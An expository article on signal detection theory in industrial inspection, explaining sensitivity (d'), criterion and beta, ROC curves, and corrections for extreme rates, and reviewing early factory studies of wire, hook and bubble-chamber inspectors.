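# Signal detection theory in inspection: separating an inspector's sensitivity from response bias

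## How hit and false-alarm rates yield sensitivity and a criterion

Signal detection theory is a mathematical account of how people answer yes-or-no questions from uncertain evidence, such as whether a faint tone sounded, an X-ray shows disease or a defendant is guilty. It is mainly used to separate two causes of a person's errors, a limited ability to tell the two cases apart and a bias towards one answer. Psychologists first used it to study how people detect faint sights and sounds, and it is now also used in memory research, medical diagnosis, lie detection and the inspection of manufactured goods.

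Signal detection theory suits inspection well because an inspector examines an item and then accepts or rejects it. Embrey's doctoral thesis, *Signal Detection Theory in the Analysis and Optimisation of Industrial Inspection Tasks* (1976), mentions testers who listened to vacuum cleaners for mechanical faults and inspectors who rolled needles under their palms to feel whether they were straight. Some defective items still get past. The inspector may have been unable to tell such an item from a good one, or may have noticed something doubtful and let it go because the item was expensive to make, defects are rare, or a colleague's job depended on the reject count.

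These two explanations call for different remedies. Training, magnification and better lighting help an inspector who cannot see the defect, but do little for one who sees it and hesitates to reject the item. That inspector needs different instructions, different incentives or better information about how many defects to expect. In *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, Stanislaw and Todorov (1999) discuss quality-control inspectors who catch fewer faulty items as their shift goes on. They attribute the decline, in most cases, to a growing reluctance to reject items, and note that the remedies based on this explanation would fail if the inspectors were losing their ability to see the faults.

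### Origins: from a fixed threshold to a movable cut-off

The theory took its modern form in the early 1950s. Radar and sonar operators had to pick weak signals out of noise, and the Electronic Defense Group at the University of Michigan studied how people did this. According to Acoustics Today (2015), Ted Birdsall, Wilson Tanner, W. W. Peterson and others built the theory there, and the psychology students David Green and John Swets brought it into psychology. Green (2020), in *A homily on signal detection theory*, recalls that he joined the team as an undergraduate. Embrey adds that a second group worked independently at Harvard. Green and Swets's 1966 book became the standard reference, but Stanislaw and Todorov estimated that fewer than half of the studies that could have used the theory did so.

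Before this, most researchers had assumed a fixed sensory threshold. Embrey traces the idea to Gustav Fechner, the founder of psychophysics (the measurement of how sensations depend on physical stimuli), who supposed in 1860 that a stimulus above a certain strength produces a sensation and a weaker one produces none. Two observations were hard to reconcile with this view. People who expected many stimuli had lower thresholds than people who expected few, which is odd if the nervous system fixes the threshold. People also sometimes reported a stimulus when there was none. Early experimenters dealt with these false reports by telling their subjects to take more care, which made the subjects readier to say "no" whenever they were unsure.

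In the early 1950s H. R. Blackwell proposed high-threshold theory as a fix. He assumed that the threshold is too high for background activity in the nervous system to cross, so every false report must be a guess, and he corrected people's scores for guessing. Embrey finds the assumption arbitrary and objects that it leaves the observer's bias unexplained.

The idea that displaced the threshold also came from Fechner. Wixted (2026), in the encyclopedia article *Signal Detection Theory*, stresses that Fechner thought sensations vary from trial to trial because of random noise in the nervous system. On this view, when a person calls the lighter of two weights the heavier one, it did feel heavier on that trial, and the person was not guessing. Researchers in the 1950s applied this idea to tasks in which a person judges one thing at a time, and added a cut-off that the person can move.

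### Four outcomes and two rates

An item is either defective or good, and the inspector either rejects or accepts it, which makes four possible outcomes.

| | Inspector rejects | Inspector accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Defective item | Hit | Miss |
| Good item | False alarm | Correct acceptance |

The names come from laboratory detection experiments, where the "signal" was a tone or a flash. In inspection the signal is the defect, which can confuse people at first because a "hit" means the product is defective.

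Two rates summarise the table. The hit rate, H, is the share of defective items that the inspector rejects, and the false-alarm rate, F, is the share of good items that the inspector rejects. The miss rate is 1 − H and the rate of correct acceptances is 1 − F, so these add no information. Quality engineers use similar measures when they sample whole lots. The "consumer's risk" of accepting a bad lot corresponds to the miss rate, and the "producer's risk" of rejecting a good lot corresponds to the false-alarm rate.

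H is the share of defective items that the inspector rejects, not the share of rejects that are defective. A factory can easily measure the second share by checking its reject bin, but that share depends heavily on how many defects came down the line. To find H and F, someone must also know the true state of the accepted items.

Now take three imaginary inspectors, each of whom examines 1,000 items, of which 100 are defective.

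- Inspector A rejects 80 of the defective items and 45 of the 900 good ones, so H is 80% and F is 5%.
- Inspector B rejects 95 of the defective items and 180 of the good ones, so H is 95% and F is 20%.
- Inspector C rejects 80 of the defective items and 180 of the good ones, so H is 80% and F is 20%.

According to Embrey, industry most commonly measures inspection performance by the percentage of defects detected. A and C score the same on this measure, although C rejects four times as many good items. B scores highest of the three but may not see defects any better than A, because B rejects more good and defective items alike. An inspector who rejected every item without looking at it would detect 100% of the defects.

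The percentage of correct decisions is a misleading measure of sensitivity. With 10% of the items defective, A scores 93.5%, B 81.5% and C 80%, so B looks almost as poor as C, and an inspector who accepts everything without looking scores 90% and beats both. Subtracting F from H does better here, giving 75 points to A and B and 60 to C, but A and B agree only because their figures are symmetrical. The subtraction fails for two people in an example from Wixted. One has a hit rate of 84% and a false-alarm rate of 16%, and the other has rates of 98% and 50%. The differences between their rates are 68 and 48 points, although in the theory the two people have exactly the same ability. Embrey reports from earlier work on such indices that the ranking of a group of inspectors can change drastically with the index.

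Wixted argues that every measure of accuracy implies a theory of how people turn evidence into a decision, even measures that researchers choose in the hope of avoiding theory. So it is best to set out the theory.

### Two overlapping curves and a cut-off

Embrey explains the model with an inspector who judges coins by their look, their weight and the sound they make when dropped. The impressions vary because good coins differ slightly from one another, as do bad ones, lighting and background noise change, and the inspector's nervous system adds random activity. Most bad coins still give a stronger impression of badness than most good coins.

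The model combines all the cues about a coin, such as its look, weight and sound, into a single number, the strength of the evidence that the coin is defective. One way to calculate this number is to divide the probability that a bad coin would produce those cues by the probability that a good coin would. Every coin then has a place on one line, with weak evidence of a defect on the left and strong evidence on the right.

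If we plot how often good items land at each point on the line, we get a curve, and defective items give a second curve further to the right. The standard version of the theory, the equal-variance model, assumes that both curves are normal distributions (bell-shaped) with the same spread. The usual reason for assuming normal curves is that an impression adds up many small independent influences, and such sums tend towards a normal distribution. Equal spread is assumed more for convenience, and it often fails in practice, so the bubble-chamber photographs discussed below need a different calculation.

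The two curves overlap, so some good items look worse than some defective ones, and no amount of care will sort them perfectly. The inspector has to choose a cut-off, rejecting items to the right of it and accepting those to the left. H is the area under the defective curve to the right of the cut-off, and F is the corresponding area under the good curve.

Moving the cut-off to the left raises both H and F, and moving it to the right lowers both. H can rise while F falls only if the curves overlap less, because they are farther apart or narrower. The distance between the curves represents the inspector's skill with these items under these conditions, and the position of the cut-off represents the inspector's willingness to reject.

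In some settings the cut-off is known. Stanislaw and Todorov mention a psychologist who diagnoses attention deficit hyperactivity disorder when a child scores 10 or more on a checklist. The score is the evidence, and 10 is the cut-off. A factory inspector's evidence and cut-off are inside the inspector's head, so we have to infer them from H and F.

### From the rates to d', c and beta

To estimate sensitivity and the criterion, an analyst first converts the hit and false-alarm rates to z-scores. The z-score of a proportion is the point on a standard normal curve that has that proportion of the area under the curve to its left, measured in standard deviations from the centre. So z(50%) is 0, z(80%) is 0.84 and z(95%) is 1.64; by symmetry, z(20%) is −0.84 and z(5%) is −1.64. Any spreadsheet can calculate these values.

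Measure the line of evidence in standard deviations, and put zero at the centre of the good curve. Let the centre of the defective curve lie at a distance d' (pronounced "d prime") to the right, and the cut-off at a distance k. The share of good items to the right of the cut-off is F, and so z(F) = −k. The share of defective items to the right of it is H, and since their curve is centred on d', z(H) = d' − k. Subtract the first equation from the second, and k disappears:

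d' = z(H) − z(F)

The inspector's sensitivity, d', is the distance between the curves for good and defective items, in units of their common standard deviation. A value of 0 means that the inspector cannot tell defective items from good ones, and larger values mean that the curves overlap less. (In medicine, "sensitivity" means the hit rate.) If the assumptions hold, moving the cut-off k changes the hit rate H and the false-alarm rate F but not d', because k cancels out when d' is calculated.

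For the cut-off itself, the natural reference point is the place midway between the two centres, where the curves cross and the evidence favours neither answer. It lies at d'/2. The criterion, c, is the distance from there to the cut-off, k − d'/2, and in terms of the two rates this comes to:

c = −0.5 [z(H) + z(F)]

A positive c means that the inspector is reluctant to reject and requires evidence stronger than the midpoint to do so. A negative c means that the inspector rejects on weaker evidence. When c is zero, the miss and false-alarm rates are equal.

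For Inspector A, d' is 0.84 − (−1.64), or 2.49 when calculated from unrounded values, and c is −0.5 × (0.84 − 1.64), or +0.40. The same calculations give d' and c for the other two inspectors.

| Inspector | H | F | d' | c | beta |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 5% | 2.49 | +0.40 | 2.7 |
| B | 95% | 20% | 2.49 | −0.40 | 0.37 |
| C | 80% | 20% | 1.68 | 0 | 1 |

A and B have the same sensitivity and differ only in where they put the cut-off, with A somewhat to the right of the midpoint and B the same distance to the left. Training A because B catches more defects would therefore address the wrong problem. C catches exactly as many defects as A, and would look equal to A on the usual industrial index, but C's curves lie much closer together. This means C is less sensitive and might gain from training or a better lamp.

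The last column holds beta, an older measure of the cut-off that matters for the question of payoffs. Beta is the likelihood ratio at the cut-off: the height of the defective curve there divided by the height of the good curve. At A's cut-off the heights are 0.280 and 0.103, so evidence of just that strength is 2.7 times as likely to come from a defective item as from a good one, and A rejects only when the ratio is at least that high. B rejects even when the evidence favours "good" by the same factor. The formula is easiest to write with a natural logarithm:

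ln(beta) = [z(F)² − z(H)²] / 2

which is equal to c multiplied by d'. Response bias is the general name for what c and beta both measure, and with d' fixed they move together. When d' differs they come apart. If C adopted A's criterion of +0.40, C's beta would be about 2.0 and not 2.7, simply because C's curves are closer together. This is why Stanislaw and Todorov report that many researchers now prefer c: it is unaffected by changes in d'.

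Suppose that by the end of a shift A's hit rate has dropped from 80% to 60%. If A's sensitivity is unchanged and only the cut-off has moved, F must have dropped too, to about 1.3%. If A's sensitivity has fallen and c is unchanged, F must have risen to about 14.5%. The false-alarm rate is therefore needed to tell the two explanations apart. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, criticize research on vigilance, the study of how well people watch for rare events over long periods, because many experiments have reported only the detection rate. They add that people make hardly any false alarms in many of these tasks, so F has no room to fall and a more cautious cut-off looks just like a loss of sensitivity.

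### The ROC curve

An inspector with a fixed sensitivity can produce many pairs of H and F, one for each position of the cut-off. Plotting all these pairs, with F on the horizontal axis and H on the vertical axis, gives a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The following table gives some points on the curve that A and B share and on C's curve.

| F | H when d' = 2.49 | H when d' = 1.68 |
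|---|---|---|
| 1% | 56% | 26% |
| 5% | 80% (Inspector A) | 52% |
| 20% | 95% (Inspector B) | 80% (Inspector C) |
| 50% | 99% | 95% |

Going down a column shows the effect of relaxing the cut-off, and going across a row shows the effect of skill. C can match A's hit rate only by accepting four times A's false-alarm rate. At A's false-alarm rate, C would catch only about half of the defects.

Higher curves bow further towards the top left corner, where H is 100% and F is 0, and the diagonal from corner to corner represents an inspector who cannot discriminate at all. The area under the curve is thus another measure of sensitivity, ranging from 0.5 for chance performance to 1 for perfect discrimination. It equals the share of pairs the inspector would get right if shown one defective and one good item side by side and asked which was defective. Under the equal-variance model, this share is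 about 96% for A and B and about 88% for C. Laboratory researchers like this method because a choice between two items involves no cut-off, but few production lines present items in such pairs.

To trace an inspector's actual ROC curve, researchers need the inspector to use different cut-offs. They can change the payoffs or the share of defective items, or ask for a rating from "certainly defective" to "certainly good" instead of a yes or no. Each boundary between two ratings serves as a cut-off, so six ratings give five points from one session. Plotted in z-scores, the points should fall on a straight line, and a slope of 1 supports the assumption that the two curves have equal spread. A single pair of rates, such as A's, cannot test that assumption because it yields a d' whether or not the model is true.

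The shape of the curve also distinguishes signal detection theory from the threshold view it replaced. In Blackwell's threshold model, a defect either crosses the inspector's threshold, with probability p, or leaves no trace, in which case the inspector guesses "defective" at some rate. Good items never cross the threshold, so F is the rate of guessing. The hit rate is then H = p + (1 − p)F, and solving for p gives the correction for guessing, p = (H − F)/(1 − F). For our inspectors, p is 79% for A, 94% for B and 75% for C. This puts B well ahead of A and A only slightly ahead of C, whereas signal detection theory gives A and B equal sensitivity.

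The two accounts make different predictions. If Inspector A became lenient enough to raise F to 20%, the threshold account predicts a hit rate of about 83%, because A would only be guessing more often. Signal detection theory predicts 95%, because A would now reject faintly suspicious items that previously passed, and those items are disproportionately defective. The threshold account implies a straight ROC, while the normal curves imply a curved one. Wixted notes that researchers have long argued over these shapes, in memory research and elsewhere, and that people can usually say how sure they are, which is easier to explain if the underlying evidence comes in degrees. A 2024 study of mouse vision, *Signal Detection Theoretic Estimates of the Murine Absolute Visual Threshold*, compared the two methods on the same animals. The thresholds it estimated with the guessing correction depended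 on the animals' bias, but those it estimated from d' did not. Determining which account fits a particular inspection task requires measuring several points on the ROC.

### The cut-off that pays best

Whether A's cut-off is better or worse than B's depends on the consequences of each kind of error. An inspector of spacecraft parts should reject on slight suspicion, but someone inspecting a cheap item for an undemanding customer need not.

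The theory specifies the best criterion exactly, in terms of beta. Rejecting a defective item is better than accepting it by the value of a hit plus the cost of a miss, since the inspector gains the one and avoids the other. Rejecting a good item is worse than accepting it by the value of a correct acceptance plus the cost of a false alarm. For an item with a given strength of evidence, rejecting it is better on average when the advantage of rejecting a defective item, weighted by the probability that this item is defective, exceeds the disadvantage of rejecting a good one, weighted by the probability that this item is good.

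Those probabilities depend on two things: how common defects are, and how strongly this item's appearance points to one. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the item is defective are the odds before anyone looked at it (the share of defective items divided by the share of good ones) multiplied by the likelihood ratio of the evidence. Rearranging gives a rule: reject when the likelihood ratio exceeds

optimal beta = (share of good items / share of defective items) × (value of a correct acceptance + cost of a false alarm) / (value of a hit + cost of a miss)

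where all costs count as positive numbers.

The first fraction depends on the defect rate. When defects are rare, it is large, and the inspector should require strong evidence before rejecting an item, because most suspicious-looking items will be good ones from the tail of a very large population. If a batch comes from a machine known to be faulty, the fraction is smaller, and the inspector should reject borderline items. The second fraction depends on payoffs. Its numerator is the difference in payoff between accepting and rejecting a good item, so an expensive manufacturing process, which makes scrapping good product costly, raises beta. Its denominator is the same difference for a defective item, so a dangerous or embarrassing defect lowers beta. Only the ratio matters, so doubling every value and every cost leaves the best cut-off unchanged.

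The formula does not include sensitivity, so the best beta is the same for A and C if they work on the same line for the same stakes. The best c does depend on sensitivity, because c is ln(beta) divided by d'. When the best beta differs from 1, the less sensitive inspector should set a criterion further from the midpoint, in whichever direction the stakes and the defect rate favor. To have A's beta of 2.7, C would need a criterion of about +0.59, where A needs only +0.40. This makes some sense, because an inspector with poorer evidence should rely more on what is known about the batch. Two inspectors with different values of c may therefore both be behaving ideally, and a supervisor who asked them to agree on a criterion could make one of them worse.

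Embrey points out that real inspectors act on their own estimates of the probabilities and their own stakes, which may differ from the company's. An inspector who hasn't been told the defect rate may assume a wrong one. An inspector who knows that a colleague will lose his job over a high reject count has a strong personal reason to avoid rejecting items, which the company's payoffs don't include. So a beta that looks irrational given the company's payoffs might be sensible given the inspector's. Whether people come near the optimum even when the payoffs are explicit has to be tested by experiment.

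### When a rate is 0 or 1

The formulas fail if an inspector rejects none of the good items or all of the defective ones. The normal curve never reaches zero, so no finite point has 0% or 100% of the area under the curve to its left. A rate of 0 therefore has a z-score of minus infinity, a rate of 1 has a z-score of plus infinity, and d' becomes infinite or undefined.

Observed false-alarm rates of zero are common in inspection, where careful people see a limited number of items. Inspector A rejects 5% of good items in the long run, but has about a 36% chance of rejecting none in a test with only 20 good items. The test would then give an infinite d', which would be wrong because the sample was too small to reveal A's true false-alarm rate.

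Stanislaw and Todorov describe the log-linear correction as a remedy that works reasonably well. It adds 0.5 to the number of hits and to the number of false alarms, and 1 to the number of defective items and to the number of good items, before H and F are calculated. If A catches 16 of 20 defective items and rejects none of 20 good ones, H becomes 16.5/21 and F becomes 0.5/21. The resulting d' is 2.77 and c is +0.59, against true values of 2.49 and +0.40. These estimates are rough, as expected from 40 items, but usable. With 500 items of each kind, and A performing exactly at the true rates, the correction moves d' only from 2.49 to 2.48. Its advocates apply it to everyone's data, extreme or not, so that all inspectors are treated the same.

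The main alternative to the log-linear rule changes only rates of 0 and 1, replacing 0 with 1/(2N) and 1 with 1 − 1/(2N), where N is the number of items behind the rate. Hautus (1995), in *Corrections for extreme proportions and their biasing effects*, compared the two rules by simulating experiments of 20 to 400 trials with a known true d'. He ran 10,000 experiments for each combination of d', criterion and number of trials, and checked each rule's average estimate against the true value. The log-linear average was usually closer and always too low, while the alternative's could err in either direction. With a true d' of 3, a false-alarm rate of 5% and 100 trials, the log-linear average was 2.98 and the alternative's was 3.12.

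An error that is always in the same direction is easier to interpret, because a researcher can say that the inspectors are probably a little better than the figure suggests. This holds for averages, but a single lucky test, like A's above, can still come out too high. Both rules, however, were badly wrong in some conditions. Hautus found that the bias in the estimates was greatest when the cut-off was extreme. In one case, with a true d' of 1, a false-alarm rate of 95% and 100 trials, the rival rule gave an average d' of 0.56.

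Wixted therefore advises treating many rates of 0 or 1 as a sign of a fault in the test. The task may be too easy, the test may be too short, or something may be pushing people to an extreme cut-off, and it is better to fix the fault than to rely on a correction. Hautus recommends ratings, because an inspector who uses the whole scale will usually produce at least one boundary between ratings where neither the hit rate nor the false-alarm rate is 0 or 1. Factories can rarely do either. They have to work with the inspectors, items and short tests that production allows, so the value of d' may depend heavily on the correction used.

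## Electrical wires and steel hooks: the first factory studies

Embrey credits Wallack and Adams with the first published attempt to apply signal detection theory to factory inspection, leaving aside earlier work on sonar. Their 1969 paper drew on research Wallack had done two years earlier. Seven inspectors looked for electrical wires whose conductors had been nicked or scraped during stripping. The study ran into the problem of extreme rates, along with several others.

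### Wires: an exact prediction and a poor match

Each inspector examined four lots of 260 wires at random times during the week. The lots were 5, 15, 25 and 35% defective. Wallack and Adams assigned 1 unit to every correct decision and a penalty of 3 units to every error, whether a missed defect or a good wire rejected. Nobody was paid according to these units. Because the defect rates and payoffs were fixed, the theory gives the exact beta that an ideal inspector would use for each lot, which can rarely be calculated on a working production line.

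Rejecting a defective wire is better than accepting it by 1 + 3 = 4 units, and accepting a good wire is better than rejecting it by the same 4 units. The payoff fraction in the formula for the best beta is therefore 1, so the best beta is the number of good wires divided by the number of defective ones. The last two columns of the table show what this beta would mean for an inspector as sensitive as the imaginary Inspector A, with a d' of 2.49.

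| Defect rate | Defective wires | Good wires | Best beta | H at that beta | F at that beta |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 13 | 247 | 19 | 52% | 0.8% |
| 15% | 39 | 221 | 5.7 | 71% | 2.6% |
| 25% | 65 | 195 | 3 | 79% | 4.6% |
| 35% | 91 | 169 | 1.9 | 84% | 6.8% |

Under the theory, a fairly skilled inspector should let almost half of the defects in the 5% lot through, which is odd from a factory's point of view but follows from the payoffs. An inspector who did so would earn about 228 units on average. Using Inspector A's usual cut-off, which catches 80% of the defects, would earn about 200, because it means throwing out some 12 good wires to catch 10 bad ones. Accepting the whole lot without looking would earn 208.

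The inspectors' average betas generally differed from the best values, and the gap was widest in the 5% lot. The averages also did not follow the order expected if the inspectors had become steadily readier to reject as defects became more common.

Wallack and Adams suggested two reasons. The inspectors may not have adopted the payoffs they were given, or they may have been a mixture of two groups with different degrees of bias. The payoff explanation is plausible, because people employed to find nicked wires may well think that missing one is worse than wasting a good one. An inspector who privately gave a defective wire five times the weight of a good one would divide each of the best betas by five, giving 3.8, 1.1, 0.6 and 0.4. By simple subtraction, the inspector's betas would then be furthest from the best ones at a 5% defect rate, as Wallack and Adams found. But the four betas would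 still fall in the right order. A mixture of two groups would also keep that order, provided that everyone in both groups responded to the defect rate. So neither explanation accounts for the more damaging result, that the inspectors' cut-offs did not follow the defect rate.

### What was wrong with the wire study

Embrey thinks the comparison with the best betas should never have been made, mainly because Wallack and Adams did not draw ROC curves to check whether the theory fitted their inspectors, although they had printed the hit and false-alarm rates for every inspector in every lot. When these rates are plotted as z-scores, only two of the seven inspectors seem to produce a straight line, and neither line has the slope of 1 that the usual formulas for d' and beta require. In his view, d' and beta therefore mean little for these inspectors.

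He also found that the results included d' values for cases where d' could not be calculated, because an inspector had rejected no good wires or had caught every defective one. Wallack and Adams had evidently replaced the infinite z-scores with other values without telling the reader. These substitutes inflated d', and the inflated values went into the group averages.

The effect on beta can be much larger, especially in the 5% lot. Suppose an inspector rejects 7 of the lot's 13 defective wires and 2 of its 247 good ones. Beta is then about 18, close to the ideal of 19. With one good wire rejected instead of two, beta would be about 33. With none rejected, beta would depend on the false-alarm rate substituted for zero. A rate of 1% gives a beta of 15 and a d' of 2.4, half an error in 247 gives 62 and 3.0, and 0.01% gives about 1,000 and 3.8. An inspector who behaved ideally would have roughly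 a 15% chance of making no false alarms in this lot. The largest departure from the theory therefore appeared where beta was measured least reliably, and some of it may be an artefact.

Training may also have affected the results. Wallack and Adams trained the inspectors on samples with 80, 60, 15 and 35% defects, and discussed each wire with the trainee in the samples with many defects. The inspectors then practised until they could reach a set payoff. Two of the four test rates, 5% and 25%, were missing from the training, and Embrey suggests that this could account for some of the results. The best beta for a sample with 80% defects is 0.25, which means rejecting a wire even when its appearance favours "good" by up to four to one. A habit formed on such samples would be badly wrong for a lot with 5% defects.

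Embrey concludes that the experiment shows only two things: the unequal-variance model can describe some of the inspectors, and the inspectors do not appear to change their criteria with the defect rate. The second conclusion is weaker than it sounds, because the 5% lot had few defective wires and a single wire can change beta a lot. The inspectors may have made small adjustments that the experiment didn't detect. But the theory's optimal beta changes tenfold between the 35% lot and the 5% lot, and if the inspectors had made nearly that large a change, the averages should at least have been in the right order.

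### Hooks: an inspector off the curve

In the next industrial study, *The analysis of industrial inspection*, Sheehan and Drury (1971) took more care over the theory's assumptions. They reanalysed detailed results on the inspection of steel hooks, which they had published without using signal detection theory (Drury and Sheehan, 1969). The inspectors varied widely in age and eyesight, but their company considered them equally competent. They examined six batches in which 20% of the hooks had one defect, and five batches in which a similar share had two defects each.

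Embrey reports that Sheehan and Drury plotted each inspector's hit and false-alarm rates on an ROC graph and found that the theory's curves fitted most of them moderately well. One woman's results did not fit at all. It later emerged that she had been rejecting many good hooks for a surface blemish she should have ignored.

Suppose, for illustration, that she was as good as Inspector A at finding real defects, that a fifth of both the defective and the sound hooks had the blemish, and that she rejected every hook that had it. Her hit rate would rise from 80% to 84%, because some of the defective hooks she would otherwise have missed had the blemish. Her false-alarm rate would rise from 5% to 24%. She would detect a slightly higher percentage of defects than A, but her d' would fall from 2.49 to about 1.70. The ROC graph shows the difference. An inspector of A's skill who was merely quicker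 to reject hooks would catch about 96% of the defects at a false-alarm rate of 24%, while she would catch only 84%.

Sheehan and Drury argued that signal detection theory makes an error like hers easier to detect than other indices do. This is fair if the other index is the percentage of defects detected, but a count of the good hooks each inspector rejected would also have identified her. The graph also showed that she was not simply more lenient than her colleagues, but it could not show what she was doing wrong. Poor eyesight could have produced the same low d', so someone still had to look at the hooks she had rejected. The remedy was to tell her about the blemish, since neither better lighting nor a talk about being too strict would have taught her about it.

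### Were the other inspectors too reluctant to reject?

The ROC graph also showed that all the inspectors used a strict cut-off, raising few false alarms but missing a relatively high number of defects. Embrey calls this inappropriate because missed defects were expensive in this factory. The low false-alarm rate suggests that the inspectors could have caught more defects with the same skill, though they would also have rejected more good hooks.

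How far they should have moved depends on how expensive a miss was. In a batch with 20% defects there are four good hooks for every defective one, so if the two kinds of error matter equally, the best beta is 4, which is a strict cut-off. Beta should fall below 1 only if the stakes on a defective hook are more than four times those on a good one. That could easily be true if a missed hook fails under load, but calling a miss "expensive" isn't enough to show it without a figure.

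A high miss rate can also have a cause unrelated to the cut-off. See, Drury and colleagues, in *The Role of Visual Inspection in the 21st Century* (2017), report that inspectors in manufacturing generally miss defects much more often than they reject good items. They divide inspection into a search for anything suspicious and a decision about what was found, and they regard the search as the part less likely to be done well. An inspector who never looks at the damaged part of a hook will accept the hook wherever the cut-off is set.

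Search failures can look like reluctance to reject. Take an inspector with a d' of 2.49 and a neutral cut-off, who catches 89% of defects and rejects 11% of good items. If the inspector never looks at the defect on 30% of the defective hooks, and treats those hooks like good ones, the hit rate falls to about 66% while the false-alarm rate stays at 11%. The formulas then give a d' of 1.65 and a criterion of +0.42. The inspector seems less sensitive and more reluctant to reject, although the cut-off has not moved, and the right remedy would be a better way of scanning the hook. Because the hit and false-alarm rates alone cannot separate search failure, low sensitivity and reluctance to reject, Sheehan and Drury's finding is best read as showing that the inspectors behaved as if they were reluctant.

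### Age and advance knowledge

Sheehan and Drury also calculated d' for the inspectors, using published tables that assume equal variances. They found a negative correlation with age, meaning that older inspectors tended to be worse at telling good hooks from defective ones, although the company had judged all the inspectors equally competent. A lower d' suggests a problem with eyesight, search or knowledge of the defects rather than hesitation.

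Embrey questions the calculation because Sheehan and Drury judged the fit of their ROC curves by eye. Converting the rates to z-scores would have given straight lines and a proper test of the equal-variance assumption. Without that test, a difference in d' between two inspectors might partly reflect a difference in their cut-offs. He would have preferred an index that depends less on the shape of the curves, such as an estimate of the area under the ROC. He does credit them for drawing the curves at all, and for not calculating beta from inadequate information.

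Even if the correlation was real, selecting inspectors by age would be risky. See and colleagues say that after nearly a century of research, nobody has found an approach that adequately explains the differences between inspectors. In their paper, Ann Speed describes seven studies of more than 1,000 airport security officers who screened X-ray images of bags. Her team tested visual search, spatial reasoning, general intelligence and eyesight, and also looked at age and gender. In samples of reasonable size, no test or group of tests explained more than 4% of the variation in accuracy, equivalent to a correlation of 0.2. Screeners have to recognise far more kinds of object than hook inspectors do, but the result suggests that a company would do better to measure its inspectors' d' directly than to guess it from their age.

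In a second experiment Sheehan and Drury told inspectors in advance which type of defect to expect, and the inspectors' d' rose, perhaps because someone looking for one known fault can ignore irrelevant variation. Embrey describes a later experiment in which Zunzanyika and Drury (1975) gave some inspectors advance information about the likely type of defect, others feedback on their decisions, and others both. The differences between these conditions were no greater than the improvement a control group made through practice alone. A rise in d' after advance information is therefore hard to interpret without a comparison group that has had the same amount of practice.

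### Choosing a score for an inspector

In 1970, Wallack and Adams reanalyzed their wire data to compare the signal detection measures with other indices of inspectors' performance. These included measures that McCornack had reviewed in 1961, one based on Bayes' rule, and one from statistical quality control. They argued for the signal detection measures because no others accounted for the costs of the different decisions. McCornack thought the right index depends on the purpose of the inspection, because a factory that must catch every defect needs a different score from one that must not waste good product.

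The choice affects who ranks first, a finding Embrey takes from Sosnowy (1967). The three imaginary inspectors show how this happens when they examine lots of 260 wires under Wallack and Adams's payoffs.

| Index | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defects detected | 80% | 95% | 80% |
| Share of rejects that are defective, 5% lot | 46% | 20% | 17% |
| Units earned, 5% lot | 200 | 60 | 52 |
| Units earned, 80% lot | 83 | 177 | 52 |
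| d' | 2.49 | 2.49 | 1.68 |

A earns more than three times as much as B when defects are rare and less than half as much when they are very common, although neither inspector has changed. A payoff score shows how much money the inspection is making on this line at present, but it is a poor guide to who should be trained or how the same people would perform on another line.

Embrey says an ideal index should show why performance is good or bad, put costs and values on the decisions, separate sensitivity from bias, and connect inspection to general theories of human performance. He finds that d' and beta together do all of this. He particularly likes that beta has a best value, so an inspector can be compared with a standard as well as with other inspectors. His case depends on using both measures, because d' alone ignores costs and gives inspectors A and B the same score even when one is costing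 the factory a great deal.

Beta depends on d', which matters for the wire study. In a 1975 review of signal detection theory for inspection, Baker pointed out that beta can range from 0 to about 10 when d' is 1 and up to 100 when d' is 3. A cut-off three standard deviations above the mean of the distribution for good items gives a beta of 12 when d' is 1 and 90 when d' is 3.

Averaging betas makes this worse. Two inspectors with betas of 4 and 0.25 are equally far from neutral in opposite directions, but their mean is about 2.1, which makes them look reluctant to call items defective. Averaging the logarithms of beta avoids this, because the two values cancel. Wallack and Adams compared mean betas with the theoretical optimum in a group they suspected of containing two kinds of inspector, so their averages may not have described anyone in it. They also calculated the distance from the centre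 of the curve for good items to the cut-off, which does not stretch as d' grows, but the theory's optimum is stated as a beta.

Embrey also mentions a 1975 review by Dusoir, who concluded that no existing index of bias accounted for all the evidence and that looking for one that holds for every task and person might be futile. Embrey replies that Dusoir offers no usable alternative, which is a reason to keep using beta in a factory but does not answer the objection.

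Measures of sensitivity can also be unreliable. Swets, who had helped bring the theory into psychology, later gathered ROC curves from laboratory experiments and from diagnostic work in several practical fields. Straight lines fitted the curves well when they were plotted in z-scores, which supports the theory in its general form, but the slopes varied. He concluded that some accuracy indices derived from the theory could be unreliable, and that several others in common use were less reliable still.

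## Nuclear-track photographs: when the standard d' formula misleads

If an inspector's z-ROC has a slope other than 1, the evidence from good and defective items differs in spread, and z(H) − z(F) no longer measures skill alone. Wallack and Adams did not check the slope in their wire study. Embrey made this check central to his first study, in which people searched photographs for the tracks of subatomic particles. He had already analysed the same job in a 1970 paper, which he later called naive because he had not been able to plot ROC curves.

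### The scanners and their task

Physicists fire beams of particles into a bubble chamber, a container of liquefied gas in which the particles leave visible tracks. Automatic cameras photograph the tracks. One experiment may produce a million pictures, far more than the physicists can examine themselves, so the physics department at the University of Birmingham employed scanners to search them. Most particles cross the chamber without hitting anything and leave long, curved, parallel lines. When a particle collides with an atom, several prongs spread out from one point, a pattern called an event. The scanner views an image enlarged to 2.5 metres wide and looks along the parallel lines for prongs that break their symmetry. Stray tracks can look like an event, and scanners can easily mistake a prong at a very narrow angle to a beam line for part of that line.

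The managers wanted to know whether events with two prongs were harder to detect than events with four, because physicists calculated physical quantities from the number of events found and assumed that scanners found every type equally easily. The managers were also deciding whether to scrap some noisy old machines in the scanning room. Embrey also asked whether performance declined over time.

Seven scanners, each with at least a year's experience, searched for one type of event at a time in half-hour sessions. During each session they heard a quiet hiss (65 decibels), a loud hiss (85 decibels) or a recording of the scanning room (85 decibels on average). They pressed one button if a frame contained the event and another if it did not. Either button advanced the film, so the scanners set their own pace. About one frame in five contained the event. Splitting each session into three ten-minute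 periods gave 126 pairs of hit and false-alarm rates.

### Six points at a time

The 126 pairs did not fall on a line when plotted together as z-scores. This was to be expected, because the scanners differed in skill and so the points belonged to several ROC curves. Embrey then separated the pairs into 21 groups of six, one for each scanner in each ten-minute period. He fitted a straight line to each group by maximum likelihood, which chooses the line that makes the observed counts most probable. Each of the 21 lines passed a statistical test.

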